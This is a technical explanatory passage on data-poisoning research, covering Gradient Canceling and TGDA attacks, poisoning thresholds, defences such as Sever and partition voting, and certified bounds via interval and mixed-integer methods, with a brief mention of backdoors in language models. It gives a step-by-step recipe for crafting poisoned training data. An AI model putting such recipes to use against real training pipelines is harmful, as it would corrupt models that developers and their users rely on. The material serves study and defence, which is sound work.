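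Computing τ(c) requires only the target's scores on the clean data, with no training. Two networks with identical outputs therefore have identical thresholds, even if one network's layers are rescaled as in Dinh and colleagues' argument. This makes τ(c) less arbitrary than a radius in weight space, but scaling the final scores still changes it, as the three-point example shows.

The dependence on clean scores also explains why Souly and colleagues' result with 250 documents does not contradict the theory. A language model is a classifier that chooses among possible next tokens. A backdoored model does nearly as well on clean text as an unpoisoned one, so its clean gradient is close to zero and so is its threshold. The threshold becomes an obstacle when the target model does badly on clean data, which is what an indiscriminate poisoner wants.

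Even then, a high threshold applies to only one set of weights. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy by 20 points succeeds if poisoned data can produce any weights that do so. Showing that indiscriminate poisoning must fail would therefore require checking all such weights.

### Why a zero gradient does not settle where training ends

A zero gradient means that the weights minimise the loss in logistic regression, but not necessarily in a deep network. For example, the earlier network with one hidden unit computes v·max(0, ux). At u = v = 0, changing either weight alone leaves the output at zero, so the gradient is zero for any training data. These weights therefore meet the definition of reachability without any poisoned data, even though the network is useless.

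Training would almost never end at u = v = 0. Suppose the right output for x = 1 is 1 and the loss is half the squared error. Near u = v = 0, the loss is about ½ − uv, which falls when both weights are positive and grow together. Training that starts from u = v = 0.1 therefore moves away from zero and approaches uv = 1, where the output is correct. The same happens in deeper networks without intercepts. Setting all their weights to zero is one of the most destructive corruptions possible and has a threshold of zero, but ordinary training starts from random weights and moves away from it.

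Lu and colleagues require only a zero gradient because finding the true minimum of a deep network's loss is too hard. They note that one could also require the right curvature or stability. Requiring the loss to curve upwards in every direction would rule out the zero network, but it would not ensure that training reaches the attacker's target. A deep network's loss can have many minima, and the one where training ends depends on the random starting weights and the order of the examples.

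The developer's training method can also change the result. If it includes a penalty on large weights that the attacker did not expect, the poison cancels the wrong gradient. Training on small batches adds noise. To compute g, the attacker must know the network's architecture and the clean data, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic.

Real training can also depart from the theory in ways that help the attacker. Training usually stops where the gradient is small but not zero, so a ratio slightly below τ might be enough to bring the network close to the target model, and a nearby model can be just as inaccurate. An attacker can therefore learn whether a poisoned dataset does the intended damage only by retraining the network on it.

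## How much of the damage poisoning achieved in experiments

Lu and colleagues started from a large gap between the damage done by poisoning and by direct corruption. They tested TGDA, one of the strongest earlier poisoning attacks, on the convolutional network for MNIST digits. With three poisoned examples for every hundred clean ones, TGDA lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. Gradient-based corruption with a relative radius of 0.5 lowered it by 24.8 points, even though TGDA moved the weights further, by 0.74 of their original length. A fully connected network lost 1.5 points to TGDA and 20.0 to direct corruption, and logistic regression lost 2.8 and 70.9 points, respectively.

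Either no training data could produce such damaging weights, or TGDA did not find the best poison. Lu and colleagues tested this with a stronger attack, Gradient Canceling, which lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 9.6 points at the same poisoning ratio. A good part of the gap was therefore due to TGDA's weakness as an attack.

### Predicting the result of training

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) introduced an attack called Total Gradient Descent Ascent (TGDA). It treats poisoning as a game in which the attacker first chooses the poison and the developer then trains on the clean and poisoned data together. The attacker wants the trained model to have a high loss on held-out clean examples, but the poison affects this loss only through the trained weights. If the attacker holds the weights fixed, the gradient of the loss with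 respect to the poison is zero, so ordinary gradient steps don't change the poison.

TGDA instead estimates how the trained weights would respond to a change in the poison. At a minimum, the gradient of the training loss is zero, and it must still be zero at the new minimum after a poisoned value z changes slightly. This gives

dw/dz = −H⁻¹c,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights, and c is the rate at which the training gradient changes with z. Combining this with the slope of the held-out loss tells the attacker which way to change z.

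The earlier regression had 100 clean examples with x = 1 and y = 1. With one poisoned example at x = 1, H is 101 and c is −1 for a change in the poisoned label. Raising that label by 1 therefore raises the trained weight by 1/101.

The attack alternates between improving the poison and training the model. A separate network generates the poison, so the attack can produce tens of thousands of examples at once. The formula is exact only at a minimum of the loss, which a deep network in training usually hasn't reached.

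### Fixing the target and solving for the data

Gradient Canceling doesn't need to predict how training responds, because the attacker chooses the final weights in advance. It works as follows:

1. Choose target weights with low accuracy, usually by applying gradient-based corruption to a model trained on clean data.
2. Compute g, the average gradient of the clean data at the target.
3. Copy a random sample of clean examples to serve as the initial poison, and keep their labels.
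4. Compute gₚ, the average gradient of the poison at the target, and the remaining gradient r = g + ε_d gₚ.
5. Move each poisoned input a short step in the direction that reduces ‖r‖²/2. If the inputs have a permitted range, bring them back into it.
6. Recompute gₚ and move the inputs again, for 1,000 rounds in the main experiments.

Lu and colleagues then trained a new model from random weights on the clean and poisoned data together and measured its test accuracy.

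In the regression example, suppose the target weight is −1 and the attacker adjusts the label of the one poisoned example. The clean gradient at the target is −1 − 1 = −2. If the poisoned label starts at 1, the poisoned example's gradient is also −2, and r = −2 + 0.01 × (−2) = −2.02. Lowering the label brings r closer to zero, and r reaches zero when the label is −201, the same answer as before. In the experiments, Lu and colleagues changed only the poisoned pictures and kept their original labels.

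Each round takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient calculation, and the network doesn't need retraining until the poison is finished. The search can still get stuck before r reaches zero, because moving a fixed number of points is not a convex problem, unlike finding the best distribution over all possible examples.

A target with a larger corruption does more damage but usually has a higher threshold τ. Lu and colleagues prepared targets at several radii and discarded those whose τ was above the available ratio. They ran the attack on the rest, kept those where the attack's loss fell below a tenth of its initial value, and chose the one that did the most damage on validation data.

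### Results on five models

The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points. Lu and colleagues used the same three MNIST models to compare random and gradient-based corruption. Before the attacks, ResNet-18 was 94.95% accurate and ResNet-34 was 66.65%.

| Model and dataset | τ | Direct corruption | Gradient Canceling, 3% | 10% | 100% | Ratio of τ | TGDA, 3% | TGDA, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
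| Logistic regression, MNIST | 1.15 | 70.87 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 69.66 | 2.79 | 8.97 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.48 | 20.03 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 19.05 | 1.50 | 5.49 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 0.98 | 24.78 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 23.77 | 1.11 | 4.76 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.29 | 21.69 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 19.98 | 5.54 | 17.21 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 1.08 | 24.77 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 22.79 | 4.42 | 14.33 |

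At a ratio of poison to clean data of 3%, Gradient Canceling did 2.5 to 8.6 times as much damage as TGDA, and 30% to 63% as much as direct corruption. At a ratio of τ, it did 92% to 98% as much damage as direct corruption, but this requires about as much poison as clean data, or more, which few attackers could supply.

The first few percent of poison did most of the damage to the ResNets. ResNet-18 lost 13.7 points of accuracy when the ratio of poisoned to clean data was 3%, and only another 6.3 when the ratio was raised to 129%. With equal amounts of poisoned and clean data, TGDA did almost as much damage to this network as the newer attack, Gradient Canceling, so Gradient Canceling's advantage was mainly at low ratios.

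Lu and colleagues also tried gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues had designed to make a model mislabel chosen pictures. This method makes the poison's gradient point in the direction that would teach the clean model wrong answers, without aiming for any particular final weights. With 3% poison, it did slightly more damage than TGDA on all five models, but never lowered accuracy by more than 6.01 points.

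Letting the attacker replace clean examples instead of only adding poison made almost no difference. The convolutional network's accuracy loss rose from 9.55 to 9.62 points. Lu and colleagues removed the clean examples at random, so an attacker who removed the most useful ones might do better.

### Clipped pixels and defences

In the main results, the poisoned pixels could take values outside the range of a normal image, which an ordinary image file cannot store. An attacker who uploads pictures would have to clip the values to that range. Lu and colleagues report the effect of clipping for the MNIST models. They also tested Sever, a defence that removes the training examples with the most unusual gradients. The table again gives points of accuracy lost.

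| Model and ratio | Gradient Canceling | With clipping | Against Sever | With clipping, against Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 3% | 22.79 | 11.28 | 12.81 | 9.66 |
| Logistic regression, 10% | 63.83 | 26.77 | 59.79 | 25.53 |
| Convolutional, 3% | 9.55 | 5.87 | 5.55 | 4.36 |
| Convolutional, 10% | 20.10 | 12.50 | 16.55 | 11.32 |
| Convolutional, 100% | 23.80 | 13.32 | 21.05 | 12.51 |

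(For logistic regression at 3%, the paper gives 22.79 here and 22.97 in the main results.)

Clipping removes about 40% to 60% of the damage in these tests. At a ratio of 3%, the convolutional network loses 5.9 points to clipped poison, which is less than a quarter of its loss from direct corruption but five times its loss from TGDA.

Sever helps most when there is little poison, because each poisoned example then needs a large gradient to cancel that of the clean data, which makes it easier to detect. At higher poisoning ratios, the attacker can spread the same total gradient over more examples, and Sever recovers less of the lost accuracy. Clipped poison is also harder for Sever to detect, but does less damage to begin with. Two other defences, one based on each example's estimated influence and one on random changes to the training images, recovered less than one point of accuracy in every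 test.

Deep Partition Aggregation splits the training data into many parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. One poisoned example can corrupt only one vote, which makes it possible to prove that some predictions are safe. Lu and colleagues tested the defence with 1,200 and 3,000 parts at a poisoning ratio of 0.8%.

With 3,000 parts, voting reduced the convolutional network's accuracy loss under attack from 2.77 to 1.52 points. But training on such small parts had already lowered its accuracy on clean data from 99.13% to 93.15%, so under attack the defended network scores about 91.6%, while the undefended one scores 96.4%. The defence was worthwhile for logistic regression with 1,200 parts, where it prevented 3.57 points of loss and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.02 points. For the convolutional network, the reason to use the defence is its guarantee,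 which also covers untried attacks.

A developer who finds the poison after training can remove it from the data and retrain the model. Machine unlearning methods try to remove the effect of particular examples from a trained model with less computation than retraining. But *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025) concludes that these methods currently offer little benefit over retraining.

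### Less confident targets

Less confident targets have lower thresholds, so Lu and colleagues also tried halving the target weights.

| Model | τ, original and halved | Lost at 3% | Lost at 10% | Lost at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.15, 0.54 | 22.97, 44.11 | 63.83, 67.22 | 67.01, 79.55 |
| Fully connected | 2.48, 1.41 | 6.10, 9.29 | 9.77, 11.01 | 12.05, 15.33 |
| Convolutional | 0.98, 0.42 | 9.55, 12.03 | 20.10, 21.55 | 23.80, 24.56 |

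In each pair, the second number is for the halved target. Halving the target increased the damage in all nine cases, and at 3% it nearly doubled the damage to logistic regression. This improvement requires no additional poison, which suggests that better targets could improve the other results too.

The loss of 79.55 points is also larger than the 70.87 points that logistic regression lost when Lu and colleagues overwrote its weights directly. Halving a linear classifier's weights doesn't change its predictions, so the halved target would also have lost 70.87 points. Training must have ended at different weights that gave lower accuracy than the attacker's target.

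### What direct corruption bounds

If poisoning moves the weights by no more than ε, the damage it causes is at most B(ε), the largest loss of accuracy that any weight change of length at most ε can cause. The damage from direct corruption can be smaller than B(ε), so it isn't necessarily an upper limit on the damage from poisoning.

The TGDA poisoning attack moved the weights of logistic regression by 2.45 times their original length, but lowered accuracy by only 2.79 points from 92.35%. A change of that size could have removed almost all of the model's accuracy. Reversing the sign of every weight, for example, moves the weights by only 2 times their length, yet it makes the model rank the ten digits in the opposite order and get almost every answer wrong.

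Moving a model's weights a long way can be harmless because many different weights give the same predictions. Doubling all the weights of a logistic regression moves them by a distance equal to their norm without changing any predicted label. In a deep network, adding new data can also lead training to a distant minimum that is just as accurate. The distance TGDA moved the weights is therefore weak evidence of how much damage a move of that length could have done.

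B(ε) is also unknown for the models in these experiments. Gradient-based corruption gives only a lower bound on it, and at a relative radius of 0.1, random changes did about sixty times as much damage to the convolutional network as gradient-based corruption did. A poisoning attack within that radius could therefore do far more damage than the gradient-based estimate without exceeding B(ε).

With the halved target, poisoning did more damage than estimated. The true limit for logistic regression at a relative radius of 1 is at least about 82 points, because setting every weight to zero lowers accuracy by that much. The poisoned model lost 79.55 points, so it would not have exceeded the limit even if its weights had stayed within that radius.

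A developer can measure how far poisoning moved the weights only after training both a clean model and a poisoned one, and could then compare their accuracies directly instead. B(ε) would be useful in advance only if someone proved that the poison cannot move the weights further than ε. Direct corruption is more useful as a source of targets and as a sign that much worse weights exist nearby.

### Damage below the threshold

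Lu and colleagues first tested the threshold τ on small two-class problems, where the theory is most complete. One dataset had four clusters of 50 points, and every target they tried misclassified every point. Gradient Canceling reduced accuracy from 100% to zero when the ratio was at least τ.

They also ran the attack on the three-point example from the previous section. With a ratio of 0.52 and a target whose threshold was 0.67, the remaining gradient did not reach zero at any step size they tried. Dividing the target weights by 1.1 lowered the threshold to 0.51, and the attack then succeeded immediately.

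For the models in the main table, τ is harder to interpret because Lu and colleagues calculated it with the two-class formula. The proved threshold is about four times lower for the ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and eleven times lower for the 200 classes of TinyImageNet. The proved threshold is therefore about 0.29, 0.63 and 0.25 for the three MNIST models, 0.33 for ResNet-18 and just under 0.10 for ResNet-34.

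The difference matters in one of their own experiments. The targets for Gradient Canceling were models that TGDA had produced with equal amounts of clean and poisoned data, a ratio of 1. For logistic regression, the reported τ was 2.33. If τ were a real limit and training had fully converged, TGDA could not have produced this model at a ratio of 1. Assuming that they used the two-class formula here too, the proved threshold is about 0.59, which is consistent with the result.

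The same problem affects their evidence that poisoning fails below τ. With equal amounts of clean and poisoned MNIST data, Gradient Canceling could not bring the gradient to zero for targets with τ above 1. Lu and colleagues take this as confirmation of the theory, but the theory doesn't predict failure for a target whose two-class τ is between 1 and about 4, because its proved threshold is below the poisoned-to-clean ratio of 1 used here. The search may have got stuck, or the target may not have met one of the other conditions for reaching it.

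Poisoning can do severe damage even below the proved threshold, where no training data can produce the exact target weights. At a ratio of 10%, which is below that threshold, poisoning lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 63.8 points, compared with 70.9 for direct corruption. Poisoning also did 81% as much damage as direct corruption to the convolutional network and 76% as much to ResNet-18, again below their proved thresholds. In these cases, training ended at other weights that were nearly as bad as the target. For a linear classifier, these could include a less confident version of the target.

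A high τ therefore doesn't mean that a small amount of poison is harmless. In the regression experiments, where there is no threshold, Gradient Canceling reached its target at every ratio tested. Smaller amounts of poison only had to lie further from the clean data.

### Frozen feature extractors

Many developers download a network that someone else has trained to turn pictures into useful features, keep its weights frozen, and train only a new linear layer on top. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether poisoned pictures can still damage such a system. Because only the last layer can change, the training problem is much closer to the linear models in the theory.

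One test used a ResNet-18 trained on unlabelled CIFAR-10 pictures, with a linear layer then trained on the labelled ones. The other used a larger ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, again with a linear layer fitted to CIFAR-10. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell from its clean values of 89.71% and 93.03%.

| Attack | ResNet-18, 3% | ResNet-18, 100% | ResNet-50, 3% | ResNet-50, 100% |
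|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct corruption (no poison) | 36.56 | 36.56 | 43.64 | 43.64 |
| Gradient Canceling, any pixel values | 29.54 | 36.56 | 39.35 | 43.55 |
| Gradient Canceling, constrained pictures | 2.50 | 14.38 | 4.40 | 16.98 |
| Feature matching, looser constraint | 12.44 | 24.57 | 33.45 | 43.40 |

Without constraints, 3% poison did at least four-fifths as much damage as direct corruption. But at this ratio, the poisoned ResNet-18 inputs looked like noise, with values about 100 times as large as those of clean pictures. With equal amounts of clean and poisoned data, the values were still about five times as large.

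When the researchers clipped the values and penalised differences from clean pictures, the ResNet-18 accuracy loss at 3% fell from 29.54 to 2.50 points. Constraints reduced the damage much more here than in the MNIST experiments. The attacker has to produce particular features by changing pixels, and small changes may not be enough.

To deal with this, feature matching first uses Gradient Canceling to find harmful features, without considering any pictures. It then looks for pictures that produce similar features, while penalizing differences from clean pictures. This did considerably more damage than constrained Gradient Canceling, but with 3% poisoning, a stricter penalty cut ResNet-18's accuracy loss from 12.44 to 6.30 points. In the ResNet-50 test, about a tenth of the poisoned pictures had abnormal pixel values, which a simple filter might catch.

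The researchers also let the attacker insert harmful features directly, without constructing images to produce them. At 3% poisoning, the ResNet-18 system's accuracy fell by 36.61 points, almost the same as the 36.71 from direct gradient-based corruption of the linear layer in that experiment. With equal amounts of clean and poisoned features, the drop was 37.56 points, another case where poisoning exceeded the estimate from gradient-based corruption. The difference is small and could be a result of how training ended.

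These tests suggest that the attacker's main obstacle is making pictures that look normal, at least when only a linear layer is trainable. Training the linear layer on harmful features reliably causes the intended damage.

### Images that are hard to poison

Weight changes can also help predict the success of a different attack, targeted poisoning. In this attack, the attacker tries to make the model give one chosen test image a chosen wrong label. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Samples Are Equal*, looked for ways to estimate how hard this is for each image without carrying out the attack.

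Their first measure, poisoning distance, uses a small parameter corruption. Starting from the clean weights w, they compute the gradient g of the loss for the chosen wrong label on that one image. They then find

δ = the smallest η > 0 for which the weights w − ηg give the image the wrong label.

A binary search over η finds δ. A larger δ means the model needs a larger step before it makes the desired mistake, so poisoning should be harder. The length of the weight change is δ‖g‖, not δ as its name suggests, so two images with the same δ can require changes of different lengths. A shorter change in another direction could also cause the mistake.

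The corrupted weights also have a threshold τ, which Xu and colleagues calculate with the formula for the correct number of classes. For one CIFAR-10 image and all nine wrong labels, the δ values take 1.3 seconds to compute and the τ values take about 30 seconds.

A third measure, ergodic prediction accuracy, needs no corruption. It is how often the model labels the image correctly throughout clean training, averaged over several runs. An image the model labels correctly early and consistently should be harder to poison.

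Xu and colleagues tested the measures with gradient matching on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. In each class, they chose the 50 images with the highest prediction accuracy during training and the 50 with the lowest. They attacked each image with every combination of nine wrong labels and eight sets of initial weights, for a total of 72,000 attacks. For pictures of planes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the high-accuracy images and 94% of the time on the low-accuracy ones.

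Prediction accuracy does not depend on which wrong label the attacker wants, but δ and τ do. For each class, Xu and colleagues compared the wrong label that was hardest to produce with the one that was easiest. For ships, the attack succeeded 67% of the time with the hardest label, where the average δ was 0.119, and 93% of the time with the easiest, where it was 0.085. Of the ten classes, all but cats and horses had a higher average δ for the hardest label, and all but dogs and horses had a higher average τ.

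The values vary widely around their averages. For ships, average δ differed by 0.034 between the two labels, but the standard deviation of δ within each label was also more than 0.03. The measures are therefore better at ranking groups of attacks than at predicting the result for a single image. Among images with similar prediction accuracy during training, sorting by δ or τ separated easy attacks from hard ones better than sorting by the small remaining differences in accuracy.

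The average τ values were all between 0.04% and 0.34%, well below the 1% of training images that the attacker could usually alter. τ therefore rarely rules out these attacks and serves here as a measure of their difficulty. As with backdoors, τ should be low when the target model still fits the clean data well.

Prediction accuracy during training predicted attack success less reliably outside the groups of extreme cases. On 200 randomly chosen pictures of planes, it had a correlation of −0.14 with the success of gradient matching and −0.51 with that of another attack, Bullseye Polytope. On TinyImageNet, the pattern partly reversed. For one wrong label, gradient matching succeeded in 66% of attempts against images with high prediction accuracy and 25% against those with low accuracy. Xu and colleagues suggest that the network had too few examples of each class to learn them well, which made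 its predictions during training erratic.

Poisoning more of the training data only partly compensates for an image that is hard to attack. In a test on ten CIFAR-10 images with high prediction accuracy, increasing the share of altered training data from 1% to 5% raised the attack's success rate from 64% to 73%. For ten images with low prediction accuracy, altering 0.1% of the data gave a success rate of 70%.

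## Proved limits on what poisoned training can do

Lu and colleagues start from one set of bad weights and look for data that would make training stop there. Other researchers track the weights through training, one update at a time. An attacker who acts during training can do damage that a fixed poisoned dataset may not. Tracking each update also makes it possible to prove a limit on the damage, whichever weights the attacker is aiming for.

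### Gradients that data can imitate

In federated learning, many participants train a shared model. Each computes a gradient on its own data and sends it to a server, which combines the gradients to update the model. In a gradient attack, a dishonest participant can send any list of numbers, even one that no real example would produce. This is at least as powerful as poisoning the participant's own data, because the attacker can send the gradient that the poisoned data would give.

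Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that, under certain conditions, sending false gradients during training is no more powerful than poisoning the data. They studied systems where each participant has a personal model and a penalty keeps it close to a shared one. If a gradient attack settles on a fixed gradient and brings the shared model to chosen weights, then some poisoned dataset can bring it as close to those weights as the attacker likes. The theorem requires convex losses, a constant learning rate, and a guarantee that any participant with enough honest data ends up with a personal model that matches those data. Linear and logistic regression meet the last condition if the data are varied enough.

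The first step of the proof is to find a personal model that exerts the same pull on the shared model as the gradient attack eventually does. The attacker then uses that model to label enough inputs for training to reproduce it. If the penalty is the squared distance between models, the shared model is the average of the personal ones. For example, if ten honest participants' weights all stay at 1, an attacker who wants an average of −1 needs a personal weight of −21.

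In a test on MNIST digits, ten honest participants had 6,000 images each, and the attacker wanted the shared model to label every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2, and so on. The attacker succeeded with 2,000 poisoned images, 3.3% of the honest total. This is far below the thresholds τ for logistic regression, but those apply to one model trained on all the data together. In this test, the attacker's personal model makes up one-eleventh of the average, however many images the others have.

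The poisoned images had pixel values outside the normal range, and an attack limited to valid images needed many more images. In linear regression, a single poisoned example is again enough, but its label has to grow with the square of the number of participants. Penalizing the distance itself rather than its square limits each participant's influence on the shared model. With that penalty, the gradient attack on MNIST failed.

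The theorem doesn't cover whole deep networks. Swapping two hidden units changes a network's weights but not its outputs, so clean data can't determine a unique set of weights. The theorem does apply to a final layer trained on frozen features, provided the attacker can make inputs with the required features. Lu and colleagues found it difficult to make normal-looking pictures with those features.

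Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned data can imitate gradient attacks on deep networks. Their attacker sees the current weights before every update, has a separate sample of similar data, and adds poisoned images to each batch. Harmful gradients sent directly reduced a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 to chance accuracy, even when they made up only 1% of each batch. With the same share of poisoned images, all with valid pixel values, training by plain gradient descent diverged in three of four runs.

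The poisoned images did damage less reliably than the gradients they imitated. When the developer used Adam, a training method that rescales each update, the images only slowed training down. With 20% poison, the network's best validation accuracy fell from 67.1% to between 61% and 63%, and the network took 17 to 34 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy instead of 4. A vision transformer trained with a method like Adam was also harder to damage.

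A small share of poisoned data can therefore ruin the training of a deep network, although Lu and colleagues' fixed datasets did not. But the attacker has to see the weights and supply new examples throughout training, and someone who plants examples on a website can do neither.

### An interval for every weight

A certificate against poisoning has to cover every dataset the attacker could produce, and there are often infinitely many. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) bounds the weights instead of checking each dataset. After each update, it computes a lower and an upper limit for every weight, which together form a box in weight space that no allowed poisoning can push the weights outside.

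If every set of weights in the final box labels a test image correctly, no poisoning within the attacker's budget can make the trained network mislabel that image. The share of test images that meet this condition is the certified accuracy, which is a lower bound on the poisoned network's test accuracy.

The box is a proved limit on how far poisoning can move the weights, so poisoning can be treated as a case of parameter corruption. An attacker who could choose any weights in the box could do at least as much damage as the poisoner. A certificate that limits the damage from changing a finished model's weights therefore also limits the damage from poisoning, provided it covers the whole box.

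Each update works as follows:

1. Pass the intervals for the weights and inputs through the network to get intervals for its outputs.
2. Work backwards through the network to get an interval for each example's gradient.
3. Combine these into an interval for the batch's average gradient. For each weight, assume that the attacker has poisoned the n examples that affect it most.
4. Compute the new limits, where α is the learning rate:

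new lower limit = old lower limit − α × (highest gradient)

new upper limit = old upper limit − α × (lowest gradient)

In an invented example, a model with one weight w predicts wx, and the loss is half the squared error. Every batch has ten examples with x = 1 and y = 1. The attacker can change one label per batch by up to 1, so the average label is between 0.9 and 1.1. The average gradient is w minus the average label. Training starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5, so the first gradient is between −1.1 and −0.9. After one update, w is between 0.45 and 0.55. These limits are exact, because the attacker can reach them by changing a label to 0 or 2.

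In the second update, the highest gradient is 0.55 − 0.9 = −0.35, so the new lower limit is 0.45 + 0.175 = 0.625. The lowest gradient is 0.45 − 1.1 = −0.65, so the new upper limit is 0.55 + 0.325 = 0.875. This range is too wide because the lower limit uses 0.45 for the old weight but 0.55 for the same weight in the gradient, and a weight can't have both values. Each update gives half the old weight plus half the average label, so the true range is 0.675 to 0.825.

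| Updates | Width of the computed interval | Width of the true range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.475 | 0.175 |
| 10 | 11.3 | 0.20 |

After ten updates, the computed interval runs from about −4.7 to 6.7, but the attacker can only move the real weight between about 0.9 and 1.1. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) explain in *MIBP-Cert* that each update adds the width of its own interval to the width of the old one, so the computed interval can never shrink, even when real training pulls the weights back together.

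With more than one weight, the box also contains combinations of weights that no dataset produces. For example, if changing a label raises or lowers two weights together, the box still includes points where one is high and the other is low. The method also chooses the worst n examples separately for each weight, although a real attacker has to poison the same examples for all of them. A prediction that fails the test may therefore still be safe.

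### What the guarantee assumes

A certificate covers one particular training run. It holds only if the initial weights, the order of the examples and settings such as the learning rate are the same with and without poisoning, and if each poisoned example replaces the original in the same batch. The attacker may know all of this but can change only the data. A developer who reshuffles the data needs a new certificate.

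The budget n applies to each batch. Across the whole dataset, the guarantee covers only n poisoned examples, because they could all fall in the same batch. If the attacker doesn't know the order of the examples and the poisoned ones are spread at random, the guarantee can cover more of them, but only with high probability.

If the attacker can substitute any example, the substitute's gradient could be arbitrarily large. The developer then has to clip every entry of each example's gradient to between −κ and κ, so that n substitutes can add at most nκ to the batch total for each weight. Because clipping changes the training method, the certificate applies only to training with clipping.

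The guarantee can also be useful when the developer's data already contain poison. If the poisoning made at most n replacements and left the order unchanged, the clean data are within n replacements of the received data, so the box contains the model that the clean data would have given. If a prediction is the same throughout the box, the poison has not changed it.

### Guarantees on real data

The largest tests of the method are in an earlier paper, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024). One used a network that classifies retinal scans as normal or abnormal. The researchers first trained it on scans without drusen, a type of deposit under the retina. They then trained only its last layer, using batches of 6,000 scans, half of them with drusen.

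The certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until the attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch, or 20% of those with drusen. The guarantee was much weaker against backdoors, where the attacker can also alter the test scans. Even without poisoning, changes of 0.009 per pixel at test time brought the certified accuracy below 50%.

In another test, the method gave a meaningful limit on the error of a small network that predicted household electricity use, even when the attacker could slightly alter every training example. Larger networks and higher learning rates loosened the limits. Larger batches tightened them, because n poisoned examples then make up a smaller share of each batch. Sosnin and colleagues note that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than normal training.

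On MNIST with flipped labels, the interval method never did better than the voting defence, Deep Partition Aggregation. But that defence used 3,000 models and took about 20 hours, while the interval method took a few seconds. The interval method also analyses ordinary training of a single model, usually in less than twice the normal training time.

Lorenz and colleagues get tighter limits by solving each update exactly, then putting a box around the result and starting the next update from that box. In the one-weight example, their approach would give the true range of 0.675 to 0.825 after the second update. The table compares certified accuracy, in percent, on Two Moons, a dataset of points in two interlocking crescents. The attacker can move every training point by up to ε in each coordinate.

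| Method | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullCert, an earlier interval method | 83.9 | 82.2 | 71.5 |
| Abstract Gradient Training, 2024 version | 83.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 |
| Exact within each update | 83.3 | 82.0 | 81.4 |

The extra precision matters only at the largest radius. On a breast cancer dataset with a radius of 0.01, it raised certified accuracy from 38% with FullCert to 51%.

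The same method can handle data errors that involve no attacker. Lorenz and colleagues trained a model on a health survey of 714 older adults and allowed each missing answer to take any valid value. For 95.8% of test cases, the missing answers could not have changed the prediction. This shows only that the predictions were stable, since the model was just 56.3% accurate.

### Solving the whole training run exactly

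Treating the whole of training as a single optimisation problem avoids the looseness between updates. Mixed-integer programming suits this because it combines ordinary numbers with yes-or-no choices, such as whether the attacker flips a label or whether a rectifier is on. Sosnin and colleagues compared this approach with intervals in 2025, using a classifier with ten weights, 128 training points and one flipped label. The widths in the table are totals over the ten weights.

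| Method | Total width of the intervals | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 | 2.2 |
| Exact within each update | 198.5 | 290 |
| Exact over all 14 updates | 15.3 | 3,240 |

Solving the whole run gave intervals 22 times narrower, but took almost 1,500 times as long. Most of the improvement came from linking the updates, since solving each one separately reduced the width by less than half. The researchers also retrained the model with every possible label flip. For each weight, some flip reached the lower limit and another reached the upper limit, so no box could be tighter. The method still failed to certify some predictions that no flip could change, because the box contains combinations of weights that no flip produces.

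*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes this last source of looseness by including the test in the same problem. The program contains the attacker's choices, every training update and the final predictions, and it maximises a measure of damage such as the number of test errors. It therefore considers only weights that some allowed dataset produces. The solver maintains two values, the damage from the worst attack found so far and a proven upper limit on the damage. When the two are equal, the answer is exact. If time runs out first, the upper limit is still a valid guarantee.

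The method makes the same assumptions about the initial weights and the order of the data, and the researchers tested it only on models with a single linear layer. The training sets had 80 to 320 examples, and each run had a limit of one hour. On a crescent-shaped dataset of 100 training points, the solver found the exact worst case for up to five flipped labels. With six or more, it gave only an upper limit on the damage. The earlier methods certified an accuracy of 0% on the same small problems, partly because one poisoned example has more influence in a small dataset.

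When the attacker can flip only a few labels, trying every combination can also give an exact answer. There are about 4.1 million ways to flip up to four of 100 labels, and a program can retrain a tiny model on each. Trying every possibility is impossible when the attacker can change the inputs by any amount up to a limit, so mixed-integer programming is much more useful in that case.

In one such case, the attacker could change 50 of 320 numerical labels in a diabetes dataset by up to 0.5 each. The solver found the attack that most raised the average training loss over the whole run. That attack made the loss swing up and down instead of settling. A method that designs attacks around a single endpoint would not search for this kind of damage.

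The formulation also covers networks with hidden layers, but the problem quickly becomes enormous because it needs a separate yes-or-no choice for every rectifier each time an example passes through it in training. A network with 100 rectifiers, trained for 1,000 updates on batches of 100 examples, would need ten million of these choices.
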